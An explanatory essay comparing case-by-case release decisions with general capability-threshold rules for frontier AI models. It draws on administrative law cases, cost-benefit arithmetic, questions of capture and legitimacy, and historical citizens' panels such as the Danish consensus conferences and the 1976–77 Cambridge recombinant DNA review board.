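# Case-by-case verdicts or general rules: how to decide which AI capabilities are released

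## What a case-by-case decision and a general rule are, and how to compare them

Societies have two basic methods for deciding which new technologies go into use. A case-by-case decision, or verdict, is a ruling on one product, model or site, made after examining it. A general rule is a requirement set in advance for every case that fits a stated description. Drug regulators mostly issue verdicts. A company submits a medicine, and officials decide whether it may go on sale. A speed limit is a general rule because it is set in advance for all drivers on a road.

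Both methods can be used for frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones in use. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) reserves the term for models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. Somebody needs to find out whether a new model has such capabilities before the developer releases it, that is, makes it available to anyone outside the company.

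Suppose a company has just finished such a model. In testing, it finds and exploits software flaws about as well as a skilled professional. It gives a novice little help with pathogens. It refuses most harmful requests, though clever phrasing sometimes gets past the refusals. The company wants to start selling access next month.

Under the case-by-case method, the company hands the model to an agency or a panel. The examiners run their own tests, question the engineers, hear from hospitals and banks that want to find flaws in their own systems before criminals do, and then issue a ruling that applies only to that model. Anderljung and colleagues describe a range of options, from unrestricted deployment, through deployment with safeguards, to no deployment. A safeguard is any measure that lowers a model's risk, such as refusal training, monitoring or limits on access. For example, the examiners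 might let vetted security firms use the model for sixty days and then reassess.

Under a general rule, most of the thinking was done a year earlier, when somebody set a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which extra duties begin. Suppose that any model solving more than half of a fixed set of hacking exercises falls into the second capability tier, the band between two thresholds. Every developer with a second-tier model must check customers' identities, monitor use and secure the weights, the trained numbers that make up the model. The company's model solves 61 percent, so the company puts these safeguards in place and starts selling the model on schedule, and nobody asks whether this particular model should be released. Developers already run tier schemes of this kind, and in 2026 the United States government also made case-by-case decisions about individual models.

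### Two ends of one scale

The legal philosopher Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, notes that a rule covers a class of events, and that class rarely fits the rule's purpose exactly. A minimum driving age of sixteen is meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road, but it bars some careful fifteen-year-olds (over-inclusion) and admits some reckless adults (under-inclusion). The hacking threshold would make both kinds of error. It would catch a model that had merely memorised the exercises, and it would miss one that scores 49 percent alone but far more with a cheap software tool attached.

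According to Schauer, officials decide by rule when they follow the rule's text even where it gives the wrong result. If they set the text aside whenever it conflicts with the rule's purpose, they are using a rule of thumb. So an agency that waives its tier table every time an applicant makes a good argument is deciding case by case, even if its statute calls the table a rule. Schauer also describes a mixed practice, in which an official looks for the best result each time but counts the value of a stable rule as one of the reasons. These practices lie on a continuum, varying in how large the categories are and how firmly officials hold to them.

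Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, instead distinguishes general rules from case-by-case decisions by whether a law gets its content before people act or afterwards, in front of a judge. A list of banned chemicals settles in advance what is prohibited, while a ban on releasing "hazardous" substances leaves a judge to decide later which substances count. Kaplow adds that this difference may vanish for licences, because the official answer comes before the activity either way. Permission to release a model works like a licence in this respect. The remaining difference is whether an authority answers a question once for a whole class or again for each applicant.

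Kaplow also points out that rules can be subtler than verdicts, though people commonly assume the opposite. Tax codes, for example, draw much finer distinctions than a jury would if asked to set a fair tax bill. A tier scheme could use forty test results, while a panel with one week and one expert might use three.

Case-by-case verdicts can turn into rules. Kaplow treats precedent as the partial conversion of an open standard into a rule. With the imagined model, the next company would ask for the same sixty-day terms, and the agency would need a reason to refuse. Aviation makes this conversion part of its procedure. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), which argues that frontier AI products should not go on sale until a regulator has accepted tests of them (approval regulation), explains that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft's design and then, separately,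 the manufacture of duplicates. One ruling on a design therefore applies to every aircraft built to it, much as one ruling on a model would apply to every copy.

Rules need people to apply them. Schauer's police officer may ticket anyone driving above fifty-five miles per hour and has no say over the limit, but still has to establish how fast the car was going. Measuring a model is harder. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, examine rules that apply above a set amount of training computation. Applying such a rule takes a good deal of case-by-case judgement, because someone has to decide whether to count the computation spent on generating artificial training data, on runs that crashed and restarted, and on experiments that failed.

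American administrative law calls making general rules "rulemaking" and deciding individual cases "adjudication." According to *Administrative Procedure Act*, a guide from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), rulemaking governs future conduct, while adjudication, which includes licensing, ends in an order about particular rights and duties. The line between the two is not always clear, and agencies normally combine them.

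The U.S. Supreme Court explained why agencies need both general rules and case-by-case decisions in *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1947). Managers of a utility holding company had bought its shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission was considering their plans to reorganise it. They had committed no fraud, and no rule forbade the purchases, but the Commission refused to let them profit and the Court upheld the refusal. The Court held that agencies should fill gaps in a statute by general rule as much as possible. But they must keep the power to decide individually when they could not have foreseen a problem, when they have too little experience to fix a rule, and when the problem is too specialised and variable for a rule to capture. Frontier models plausibly meet all three conditions, which supports making some decisions case by case, though the lack of experience should fade with time.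 The drawback of individual decisions is that people may learn the standard only after they have acted, as the managers did.

### Three meanings of "public"

People who want "public" decisions about AI may mean different things. Some want lay citizens to decide. Consensus conferences and citizens' juries do roughly this. In a consensus conference, a small panel of citizens questions experts in public and writes a joint report. In a citizens' jury, a small group, usually chosen by lot, hears witnesses on a set question and answers it. Others want a public authority, such as a regulator, a minister or a court, to decide instead of a private company. Some mainly want openness, so that anyone can read the decision and the reasons for it.

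Any of these can occur without the others. A ministry can block a model by confidential letter. A citizens' jury can deliberate in private and answer yes without giving reasons. A company can publish its full reasoning for a release that no outsider had a say in. A company can also put its reasons in writing without making them public. European Union rules require companies to explain in model reports why they are proceeding with deployment, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), but how open that makes the decision depends on who can read the reports.

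All three meanings can apply to either method. Citizens can draft a general rule as well as judge a single model, and a legislature can pass an act about one dam. But published reasons matter more for verdicts, because anyone can read a rule and work out roughly how it applies to them, while the next applicant can learn very little from a verdict without reasons. Courts need the reasons too. The Supreme Court had thrown out the Commission's first order in the Chenery dispute because the stated grounds did not support it, and it insisted that agencies explain the basis for their decisions clearly enough that judges don't have to guess.

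### What the ruling is about

Developers release a capability, such as skill at hacking, only as part of a model. The model usually comes inside a product with filters and a user interface, and customers put that product to some use. A ruling can apply to the capability, the model, the product or the use. It might bar every model that can do a certain thing, approve one set of weights, approve one product with its safeguards switched on, or permit hacking assistance only for licensed security testers.

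The choice between model and system has practical consequences. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) propose that a model consists of trained parameters and architecture, and a system consists of the model plus other components, including an interface. They found that existing legal and technical definitions often blur this boundary, and they trace what happens when a remedy targets only the model or only the system. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used in training. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures, but the data may well have remained in the underlying model, which the disclosures did not change. In China, a court convicted the developers of an application called AlienChat of producing obscene material. It held them responsible, rather than the maker of the underlying model, because it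 found that components they had added led the model to produce the material.

A ruling on a model can also become outdated even if the model's weights don't change. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a reasoning model reliably does better on many tasks when given more computing time, and that surrounding software adds further ability. They would have the law focus mainly on large AI developers, identified for example by annual research spending, rather than on models or uses. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 applied a spending threshold to models instead, set at a training cost of $100 million. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats all such thresholds as compromises between what should be scrutinized and what can be measured.

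General rules suit capabilities, since a capability describes a class of models. Case-by-case verdicts better suit a model together with its safeguards, because examiners can test that combination directly. If a rule about hacking ability is compared with a verdict on a finished product, any difference in results may therefore come from what was judged rather than from the method.

### The stages of release, and which ones a developer can undo

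| Stage | Who can use the model | What the developer can take back |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's own staff | Access and the model itself, unless someone steals or leaks the weights |
| Chosen partners | Vetted firms or researchers, usually through the developer's servers | Access and the model version, but not what partners have already done with it |
| Hosted access | Paying users or the general public, through the developer's servers | Access and the model version, but not what users have already done with it |
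| Downloadable weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Nothing |

Companies use AI systems internally before releasing them, so a check at release will miss that use. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe companies running "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, sometimes with access to the company's code and the ability to launch training runs. The laws they reviewed in January 2026 differ on internal use. California's and New York's frontier AI acts address it explicitly but leave key terms such as "extensively" undefined. A proposed federal act would have enforced its requirements only once a system left the company.

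Mistakes are partly reversible while a model runs on the developer's servers, because the developer can update or shut down every instance if a problem appears. For this reason, *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends beginning with a few selected deployers. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019, publishing four sizes over nine months while it and outside partners studied possible harms. A staged release also depends on keeping the weights secure. Stability AI planned one for its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, beginning with hosted access, but the weights leaked twelve days later, as *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts.

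Developers cannot take back model weights once they are published. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists two methods they can still try, tracing which later models descend from theirs and marking the weights so that copies remain identifiable, but neither recovers a copy. Published weights also come without the safeguards that run on the developer's servers, so a decision that approved a model together with its filters no longer applies to what people have. A decision-maker who wrongly approves a hosted model can learn from the mistake in time to act on it, but an open-weight model has to be checked before release.

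### Four tests for comparing the methods

In *The Legislative Resolution of the Rulemaking Versus Adjudication Problem in Agency Lawmaking*, Mayton described a consensus that American agencies make policy better by rule than by individual case. The argument was that rulemaking lets more people take part, develops policy faster, and leads to more uniform application. These claims are partly empirical, so checking whether they hold for AI requires measurable definitions.

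Legitimacy here means that the people affected by a decision, including those who dislike it, accept it as rightly made. The most direct way to measure it is to survey the people the decision went against. *Public involvement in the priority setting activities*, a health care case study, instead uses the word to mean the moral authority of the decision-makers, which a fair process may strengthen. Health researchers have also built an audit tool around four conditions proposed by Daniels and Sabin and set out in *Does accountability for reasonableness work*: decisions are public, they rest on relevant reasons, people can challenge them, and something enforces the other three conditions. Such an audit is useful and cheaper than a survey, but it measures only procedure, so a survey is still needed to find out whether good procedure produces acceptance.

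Speed is the time a decision takes. For a case-by-case verdict, it is the number of days from a complete application to a ruling, with the slowest cases reported alongside the median. A general rule needs the same measurement for placing a model in a tier, plus the time it takes to write the rule and later to amend it. These times should be reported separately, because a tier system might sort models in a day but take two years to correct. Under the ordinary American procedure, an agency must give notice and take comments, and the finished rule usually takes effect no sooner than thirty days after publication, according to ACUS.

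Capture occurs when a decision-maker comes to favour the interests of those it regulates or of political patrons. It is the hardest of the four to measure, because the people involved have reason to hide it. For case-by-case decisions, a fairly clean test would be to give examiners the same file with the company's name changed and compare the rulings. For a general rule, researchers can compare the final text with what companies asked for and see who gained an exemption. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) treats capture by established companies and abuse of power by the state as separate dangers, and proposes cooling-off periods and panels of mixed membership to guard against the first. Staff moves between agency and industry are easy to count but are weak evidence of capture, since an agency may need people who have built such systems. Gaming is a separate problem, because it can happen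 even if every official is honest. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect some developers to keep models just under a threshold, which would show up as a cluster of models below it.

Consistency is whether similar cases get similar outcomes, across decision-makers and over time. One way to measure it is to give two bodies the same cases, see how often they agree, and correct for chance. Two panels that each approve 80 percent of models at random will agree 68 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If two panels with those approval rates actually agree on 84 percent of models, Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, is (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or 0.5, which means they achieved half the possible improvement over chance. Decisions with a high score can still be wrong, since two laboratories running the same flawed test will put a model in the same wrong tier every time.

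This test is as important for general rules as it is for verdicts. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that two American states could adopt thresholds that look alike but count training computation differently, and so disagree about whether the same model is covered.

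## When a rule costs less or errs less than separate decisions

Writing a general rule takes research, consultation and often litigation before anyone applies it. Deciding case by case takes little setting up, but the authority has to repeat much of the work for each applicant. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, analysed this difference in economic terms by comparing rules with standards, which are laws such as "drive with reasonable care" whose content a judge fills in after someone has acted. Rules usually cost more to write than standards but less to apply, both for the officials who enforce them and for the lawyers who have to predict what those officials will decide.

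Whether a rule is worth writing depends heavily on how many cases it will cover. It makes sense to study a bend once and post a speed limit if thousands of drivers take it every day, but a legislature that studies a dispute in advance will probably waste its effort if the dispute comes up only once in ten years. The cases also need to be alike, because a limit that suits cars may be wrong for loaded lorries, and every extra distinction makes the rule more work to write.

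An agency has roughly the costs of a standard if it examines each frontier model under a broad duty of safety, and it has the costs of a rule if it publishes a table of capability tiers.

### The break-even number of releases

A short formula expresses the core of the argument. Let F be the cost of setting a method up, c the cost of handling one release, and e the expected cost of mistakes per release. R stands for the rule and V for verdicts. Over n releases the rule costs F_R + n(c_R + e_R) in total, and verdicts cost F_V + n(c_V + e_V). The two totals are equal at

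n* = (F_R − F_V) / ((c_V + e_V) − (c_R + e_R))

The break-even number of releases, n*, is the extra cost of writing the rule divided by what the rule saves on each release. If that saving is positive, the rule is cheaper whenever it covers more than n* releases before it needs rewriting.

The figures below are invented, in millions of dollars.

| | General rule (R) | Verdicts (V) |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up the method (F) | 20 | 2 |
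| Handling one release (c) | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Expected cost of error per release (e) | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The rule costs 18 million more to set up and saves 0.9 million per release, so n* is 20. Suppose developers release 30 models a year. A rule that lasts a year costs 47 million in total, against 56 million for verdicts. If the technology changes so fast that the agency must rewrite the rule every six months, each version covers only 15 releases and costs 33.5 million, against 29 million for verdicts. The rule has to last eight months to break even. (It has to last nearly nine if the agency pays the 2 million for setting up verdicts only once, as it probably would.)

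The result depends heavily on the error figures, which are the hardest to estimate. If the rule's expected error cost doubles to 1.2 million, the break-even number rises from 20 releases to 60, or two years' worth. At 1.5 million the saving disappears, so no number of releases can justify the rule.

A rule may also get worse over time. If its error cost starts at 0.6 million dollars but rises by 10,000 dollars with each release, it breaks even at the 23rd release instead of the 20th. If the cost rises by 50,000 dollars each time, the rule never breaks even, because its savings run out at the 19th release, before it has recovered half of the extra set-up cost.

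### Rare disasters, evasion and planning

The error term is an average, which can hide rare catastrophes. Suppose one method carries an extra 1-in-10,000 chance per release of a disaster costing $10 billion. That adds $1 million to its expected error cost, more than the $0.9 million difference in the example. Nobody could check these odds from experience, because at 30 releases a year such a disaster would happen about once in 333 years.

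Other industries set limits on very small risks. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite the American aviation standard, under which failures that prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Aviation regulators have data from decades of flights and component tests, but Koessler and colleagues consider risk estimates for AI still highly unreliable.

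A general rule and case-by-case decisions can also have the same average error but fail in different patterns. A badly placed threshold puts every model of a certain kind in the wrong tier until somebody amends it. Examiners who judge models separately are more likely to make scattered mistakes, unless they share a faulty test.

Publishing a threshold changes behaviour too. A developer can stop just below it, which can make the rule's errors more harmful than the agency estimated. But developers can also exploit case-by-case verdicts by exaggerating what a safeguard would cost, since they know the figure and the agency doesn't. If the agency asks a developer to estimate risk, a fixed limit gives the developer a reason to produce a low estimate, as Koessler and colleagues note.

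But the formula omits one of the main benefits of rules. Kaplow emphasises that people are more likely to follow a law if they can easily find out what it requires. A developer that knows the tier table can build the safeguards while the model is still in training, whereas one facing an open-ended review has to guess what the examiners want and may learn after months of work that it guessed wrong. Review also takes time, and takes longer if several models are waiting at once.

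### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

The rule's error figure combines the cost of needless safeguards (over-inclusion) with the cost of dangerous models that the rule misses (under-inclusion). Suppose the invented tier table needlessly places 10 percent of models under heavy safeguards, at 2 million dollars each, and misses another 4 percent that needed them, at 10 million each. The expected cost per release is 0.2 million plus 0.4 million, which gives the 0.6 million in the table. Now suppose the agency lowers the threshold, which halves the misses but doubles the needless safeguards. The total is still 0.6 million, but developers and their customers now bear two thirds of it, the share that victims of missed models bore before. People who disagree about where to put a threshold may therefore agree on the facts but disagree about who should pay for the mistakes.

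The agency needs a measure more closely tied to harm if it is to reduce both kinds of error at once. Koessler and colleagues compare three measures. Training computation is easy to measure, and a developer can forecast it before training starts, but it is a poor guide to danger. The European Union's AI Act still uses it, presuming that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Tests of capabilities are a better guide but cost more. Estimates of risk, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm, would be the ideal basis if they were reliable.

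They propose using each measure for a different job. Computation would serve as a first filter, so that agencies spend money on testing only where it might matter. Capability thresholds would then trigger safeguards, and limits on risk would help set those thresholds. For instance, a government might decide that a model must not raise the chance of a cyberattack above a certain size by more than a certain amount. Analysts would then trace how a criminal could use a model to cause such an attack, and estimate the level of hacking skill at which the model would exceed the limit. Koessler and colleagues want these risk limits to inform the choice of threshold but not determine it, because the estimates are so uncertain.

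Separate verdicts, too, can refuse a harmless model or approve a dangerous one, especially when the examiner is hurried. The example assumes that errors do less damage under verdicts than under a rule because examiners have the time and skill to notice what is unusual about each model.

### How each method invites capture

A developer seeking a verdict on its own model has a lot to gain and will send its best engineers and lawyers. The people the model might harm are numerous, but most have little individually at stake, so few will still be taking part by the thirtieth proceeding of the year. They would need to take part in a rulemaking only once, which helps explain why the scholars Mayton described thought rulemaking would draw broader participation.

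Officials can also abuse case-by-case verdicts. An agency that can hold up one company's model for three months while a rival keeps selling can punish a critic or help a friend. The company will struggle to prove abuse, since the agency can always point to some difference between the two models. It may also prefer to keep quiet, because the same officials will judge its next model. Under a general rule, an official who wants to hurt one developer usually has to hurt others as well.

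But companies also have more to gain from influencing a rule than a single verdict. A company that wins a favourable verdict has to start again with its next model, while a loophole in a tier table benefits it on every release until somebody closes it. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, who could share the cost of lobbying more easily than an industry with thousands of firms, where each may hope that the others will pay. If five developers would each gain 10 million dollars from a weaker rule, they could jointly spend up to 50 million on getting it. Incumbents may even lobby for a stricter rule, because compliance costs of 20 million dollars a year are small for a company with billions in revenue and could keep a start-up out of the market.

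Officials can also write a rule in general terms that applies to only one company. In *Anaconda v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), reprinted in Open Casebook's *The Structure of Administrative Law*, the Environmental Protection Agency had proposed limiting sulphur oxide emissions in a Montana county to 7,040 pounds an hour. The county's only significant source was a smelter owned by the Anaconda copper company, which was emitting about 64,000 pounds an hour and planned to cut that to 50,000. Montana's board of health had earlier held a hearing at which Anaconda presented its views, and the state had then sent Washington a plan with no sulphur limit. Either capture of the state's officials or an honest belief that the limit was unworkable could explain the omission.

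How well a rule protects against favouritism depends on how many companies it covers. For frontier AI that number may be four or five. A threshold could be worded for the whole industry and still apply only to one developer's next model, so it makes sense to check which companies a proposed rule would cover before treating it as general.

### Who gets a hearing, and who chooses the method

American constitutional law gives people a stronger right to a hearing when officials single them out. Two tax cases from Denver established this distinction. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), landowners objected to charges for paving the street beside their land. The city had promised to hear written complaints, but the council confirmed the charges in a special session it hadn't told the owners about. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the charges, holding that the owners had a right to argue their case,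 however briefly, and to offer evidence if they needed to.

Seven years later, in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bi-Metallic Co. v. Colorado* (1915), a landowner complained that state boards had raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40 percent without giving the owner a hearing. This time the owner lost. Justice Holmes reasoned that government could not function if every owner were entitled to argue separately over such a measure, and that people affected by a general measure have to rely on their political power over those who make it. He distinguished the paving case because it involved a few people, each affected on individual grounds.

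A developer refused permission to release its model looks much more like the paving owners, while one that objects to a capability threshold for the whole industry looks like the owner in the second case. Even under a threshold, a developer may have an individual complaint, for instance that the agency scored its model wrongly. Holmes assumed that owners with complaints about their own valuations had already had the usual chance to appeal.

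Hearings add to the cost of verdicts. If each hearing costs half a million dollars in the invented example, the break-even number falls from 20 releases to 13, and the rule becomes cheaper even if it lasts only six months. Agencies may be able to avoid that cost by using rules even where few companies are involved. Anaconda demanded a trial-type hearing with cross-examination because the sulphur limit would apply to it alone. The appeals court refused, reasoning that many other people had an interest in the limit and that such a hearing could lead to endless delay.

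Congress can decide whether an agency acts by rule or case by case. The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, can set pollution standards only by rule (Lawson and Postell, 2023, *Against the Chenery II "Doctrine"*). The U.S. Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* that when a statute allows both methods, the choice lies primarily with the agency. The managers in that case had argued that the Securities and Exchange Commission could ban share purchases like theirs only for the future, and had to let them keep their gains, including more than 10 percent of the new company's common stock. The Court replied that the first case of any kind has a retroactive effect, and that the unfairness of this must be weighed against the harm of allowing a result contrary to the statute.

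Some justices were scathing about this. While the case was pending, Frankfurter (1946) complained that the Commission had not connected its ruling to any general consideration, which it could have done with a single phrase. Justice Jackson's dissent, excerpted in Laboratorium's *I Give Up* (2003), mocked the majority for deferring to the Commission's experience with a problem the Commission had never faced. Lawson and Postell point out that only four justices signed the majority opinion. They want courts to presume that agencies may not create new law through individual cases, at least when doing so takes away someone's liberty or property. They accept that current doctrine is far from their constitutional view, so an American AI agency with the power both to make rules and to decide individual cases could probably still choose between them.

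The retroactivity problem is milder when a company has to ask permission before it acts. But a developer that applies to release a model has already paid to train it. If the agency first announces a requirement in its verdict, the developer may have to redo expensive work because it couldn't plan for that requirement.

### Starting with principles

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend in *From Principles to Rules* that governments begin with broad principles, such as a duty to make frontier systems safe and secure, and move towards specific rules as they learn more. Schuett and colleagues expect detailed rules at this stage to go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking, though some requirements could be specific from the start. Regulators and outside experts would closely oversee how companies comply, while governments urgently built up their own expertise.

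A principle is general in form because it covers every developer. But somebody still has to judge what "safe and secure" requires of a particular model, so applying a principle takes nearly as much work as reaching separate verdicts. One difference is that the developer does more of the work, because it proposes the safeguards and the regulator assesses them.

The invented figures support this sequence. While rules last only six months, verdicts cost 29 million dollars per period and a rule costs 33.5 million. If experience then cuts the cost of writing a rule from 20 million to 12 million and its error cost from 0.6 million to 0.4 million, the break-even number drops to about 9 releases, and a six-month rule becomes cheaper than verdicts. Early reviews might supply the evidence for the better rule, a benefit the formula leaves out.

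However, experience should also make verdicts cheaper. If examiners learn to reuse their tests and the cost of handling a release falls from 1.5 million to 0.8 million, the break-even number rises back to 25. Verdicts would then still be cheaper than a rule that lasts six months, but not cheaper than one that lasts a year. So more knowledge favours rules only if it improves them faster than it improves case-by-case review, or makes them last longer.

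Schuett and colleagues list seven assumptions behind their recommendation and say that anyone who disputes them may prefer more rules. Several seem fairly sound, such as that the risks are poorly understood and changing quickly. The most doubtful is that regulators are better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules, because Schuett and colleagues also assume that regulators have limited expertise and limited access to information. The assumption has some merit, since even an inexperienced regulator can compare what several companies do and ask why one does less, whereas whoever writes a rule has to predict what future models will be like. But an inexperienced regulator is also easy to mislead, particularly when the company knows far more about the model.

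In the example, suppose inexperience triples the error cost of verdicts, from 0.3 million to 0.9 million. The break-even number then falls to 12 releases, and the rule is cheaper from the start, even if it lasts only six months. The rest of the plan therefore depends on the recommendation to build expertise urgently. On these figures, a government that adopted the principles but delayed the hiring would do better to publish a crude table of tiers.

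## Citizens' panels that judge a technology

Since the 1970s, some governments have put these judgements to panels of ordinary citizens, such as consensus conferences and citizens' juries, instead of leaving them to regulators. The members usually know little about the subject at first, but they have no product to sell or agency to defend. Supporters hope this will make the public more willing to accept their conclusions.

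### The Danish consensus conference

The Danish government created a Board of Technology in the mid-1980s to assess new technologies, and the Board developed the consensus conference in 1987. The Board's *Consensus Conference* lists 22 such conferences held by 2002, on subjects such as food irradiation, gene therapy and electronic identity cards. Most dealt with a whole field of technology, so the panels' reports were closer to advice on a general rule than to a verdict on one product.

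Invitations went to, for example, 1,000 randomly chosen adults. The Board then picked 14 of those who wanted to take part, mixing ages, sexes, education, occupations and regions. The group was varied but not a random sample, because people who volunteer for several weekends of study are unusual. A panel of 14 is also small enough to miss minority views. If 5 percent of the population holds some view, even a perfectly random panel of that size has about a 49 percent chance (0.95^14) of including nobody who holds it.

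The organisers set up a planning committee of six to eight specialists, as Blok (2007) describes in *Experts on public trial*. A writer, often a science journalist, prepared an introduction to the subject, and the committee had to approve it before the citizens received it.

The panel then spent two weekends preparing. Members got to know each other, studied the material and wrote the questions the conference would address. They also chose which experts to hear, from the planning committee's suggestions.

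The conference itself lasted three days and was open to the public. On the first day, 12 to 15 experts gave talks answering the panel's questions. On the second morning, the panel pressed individual experts for more detail, and the audience could ask questions. The panel then withdrew to write its report, working late into the evening to find wording that every member could support. Perko (2025) distinguishes this kind of consensus from majority voting and negotiation.

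On the third day the panel presented its report to the experts, the audience and the press. The experts could correct factual errors but had no say over the panel's opinions. The Board then sent the report and the experts' written contributions to members of parliament.

Denmark's parliament was free to ignore the panels' conclusions. The Danish Board of Technology, which ran the conferences, credited them with prompting some new regulation, including a ban on using gene tests in hiring and insurance. After the first conference, on gene technology in industry and agriculture, parliament decided not to fund work on genetically engineered animals in a research programme. Parliament might have made these decisions anyway, so it is hard to know how much the panels contributed. The government dissolved the Board in 2011, and a private foundation took over its work.

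### How a citizens' jury differs

Organisers in the United States and Germany developed the citizens' jury in the early 1970s. A jury typically has 8 to 20 members and lasts a few days. It differs from a consensus conference mainly in who controls the agenda. A consensus conference panel writes its own questions and has a say in who answers them, whereas the organisers of a jury usually set its question and invite the witnesses. The two methods overlap a good deal in practice. Hendriks (2005) describes much the same routine for consensus conferences and for the planning cell, a related method. Participants spend three or four days in briefings, presentations and questioning, with independent facilitators, and then report to decision makers.

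Panels of both kinds normally only give advice, which binds no one until a council, ministry or parliament adopts it. How seriously politicians take the advice varies by country. Dryzek and Tucker found in *Deliberative innovation to different effect* that consensus conferences on genetically modified food had quite different potential in the political systems of Denmark, France and the United States.

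### Cambridge, 1976–77: advice that became an ordinance

In Cambridge, Massachusetts, a panel's advice became law within about two months. In 1976 Harvard University planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists join pieces of DNA from different organisms. Some scientists feared that altered microbes might escape. The city council held two crowded hearings and voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. It also voted to set up the panel, called the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board.

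The city manager, James Sullivan, chose the members himself. The City of Cambridge (1976) recorded his reasons in a letter to the council. He rejected a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the supporters and opponents would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He also rejected a board of scientists because the dispute had begun among scientists and it would be hard to find knowledgeable ones without fixed views. The members he picked included a nun who worked for a hospital, a structural engineer, a public health nurse, a doctor specialising in infectious diseases and a former mayor. The letter names the city's health commissioner as chair, although the board's job was to advise the health commissioner.

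The board had to consider whether research under P3 containment might harm public health in the city. P3 was the second strictest of four levels in guidelines that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had just issued. Cambridge Day, a local news outlet, reports that the members met twice a week for four months and ran themselves like a jury. They heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. They concluded unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. By then the council had extended the moratorium by three months, so the riskier experiments had waited about half a year.

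Mayor Alfred Vellucci still wanted a complete ban. When his amendment failed, he joined the other eight council members in voting for the board's proposals, as Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research*.

The council turned a judgement about a few laboratories into a general rule. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required every recombinant DNA experiment in the city to follow the NIH guidelines. It added local requirements, such as safety training for all laboratory staff and, for P3 work, the use of specially weakened host organisms. It prohibited any experiment that the NIH considered more hazardous than P3 work. But it also created a standing committee to check each research proposal against the rules and visit laboratories. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the facility.

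The rule covered research, a use of the technology that people had thought about in 1976. By November 1980, some people in the city were calling for strict guidelines on commercial manufacture, and the council recalled the board, dormant since 1977, to study the question, according to McKibben's *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA* (1980).

### Genetically modified food and cotton

In March 1999 Denmark, Canada and Australia each held a consensus conference on food biotechnology. The Danish panel had 14 members and met for four days. Participedia's *Danish Consensus Conference on Genetically Modified Foods* (2020) reports that the members saw few direct advantages in the products then available but did not want a complete ban. They asked for strict risk assessment before anyone tested or produced modified organisms, full information for consumers, and measures against monopolies.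 They also wanted more public research, so that regulators would know as much as manufacturers. It is unknown whether any of this entered Danish policy.

A farmers' jury in Mali had a much clearer effect. Researchers there had proposed a plan with the US Agency for International Development to develop and sell cotton engineered to kill insect pests. In January 2006 the regional assembly of Sikasso, in the cotton-growing south, convened 45 farmers for five days to consider genetically modified crops and the future of farming. The organisers had drawn 269 farmers through stratified random sampling, then used further criteria to choose the 45. The jurors heard 14 specialist witnesses and had about as much time to question them as the witnesses had to speak. They also recalled seven of the witnesses for private questioning.

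The jurors worked in four groups: seven large producers, fourteen medium ones, ten small ones, and fourteen women with farms of all sizes. All four groups rejected genetically modified crops. Their verdict was not binding, but Mali's government indefinitely postponed a law needed before anyone could introduce such crops. Monsanto, which sold modified cotton seed, concentrated on neighbouring Burkina Faso instead. Mali signed a biosafety law in December 2008, but farmers' organisations have since blocked the regulations needed to apply it.

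Burkina Faso's experience with engineered cotton provides a rough check on the jury's judgement. Commercial growing began there in 2008, and by 2010 about 80,000 farmers had planted the crop. The government phased it out in 2016 because the fibres were too short, which had caused large losses. Several Malian jurors had predicted that the engineered plants would change in unintended ways, so they were partly right. Still, the rapid early adoption suggests that many farmers saw benefits, and a ban would have kept them from trying the crop.

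### Whether separate panels agree

The most direct way to test consistency is to give several panels the same task. *Involving communities in deliberation* (Roberts and Escobar, 2015) describes the first project to do this with three citizens' juries. The juries met in three parts of Scotland at varying distances from existing and planned wind farms. Each had 15 to 20 members and met on two Saturdays between October 2013 and February 2014. They considered what the key principles should be for deciding about wind farms, and why.

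Each of the three juries agreed on a list of principles despite the range of opinion within the group, according to ClimateXChange's *Citizens’ juries on wind farm development in Scotland*. This is encouraging evidence that people can work together, but it doesn't show that the juries would have made the same decisions. One jury could put protecting the landscape first and another cheap power, and both would still have succeeded in agreeing on a list. Even juries with identical lists might rule differently on a wind farm on a particular hill. To test whether their verdicts are consistent, researchers would need to give all three juries the same planning application, and preferably several, so that they could correct for chance agreement.

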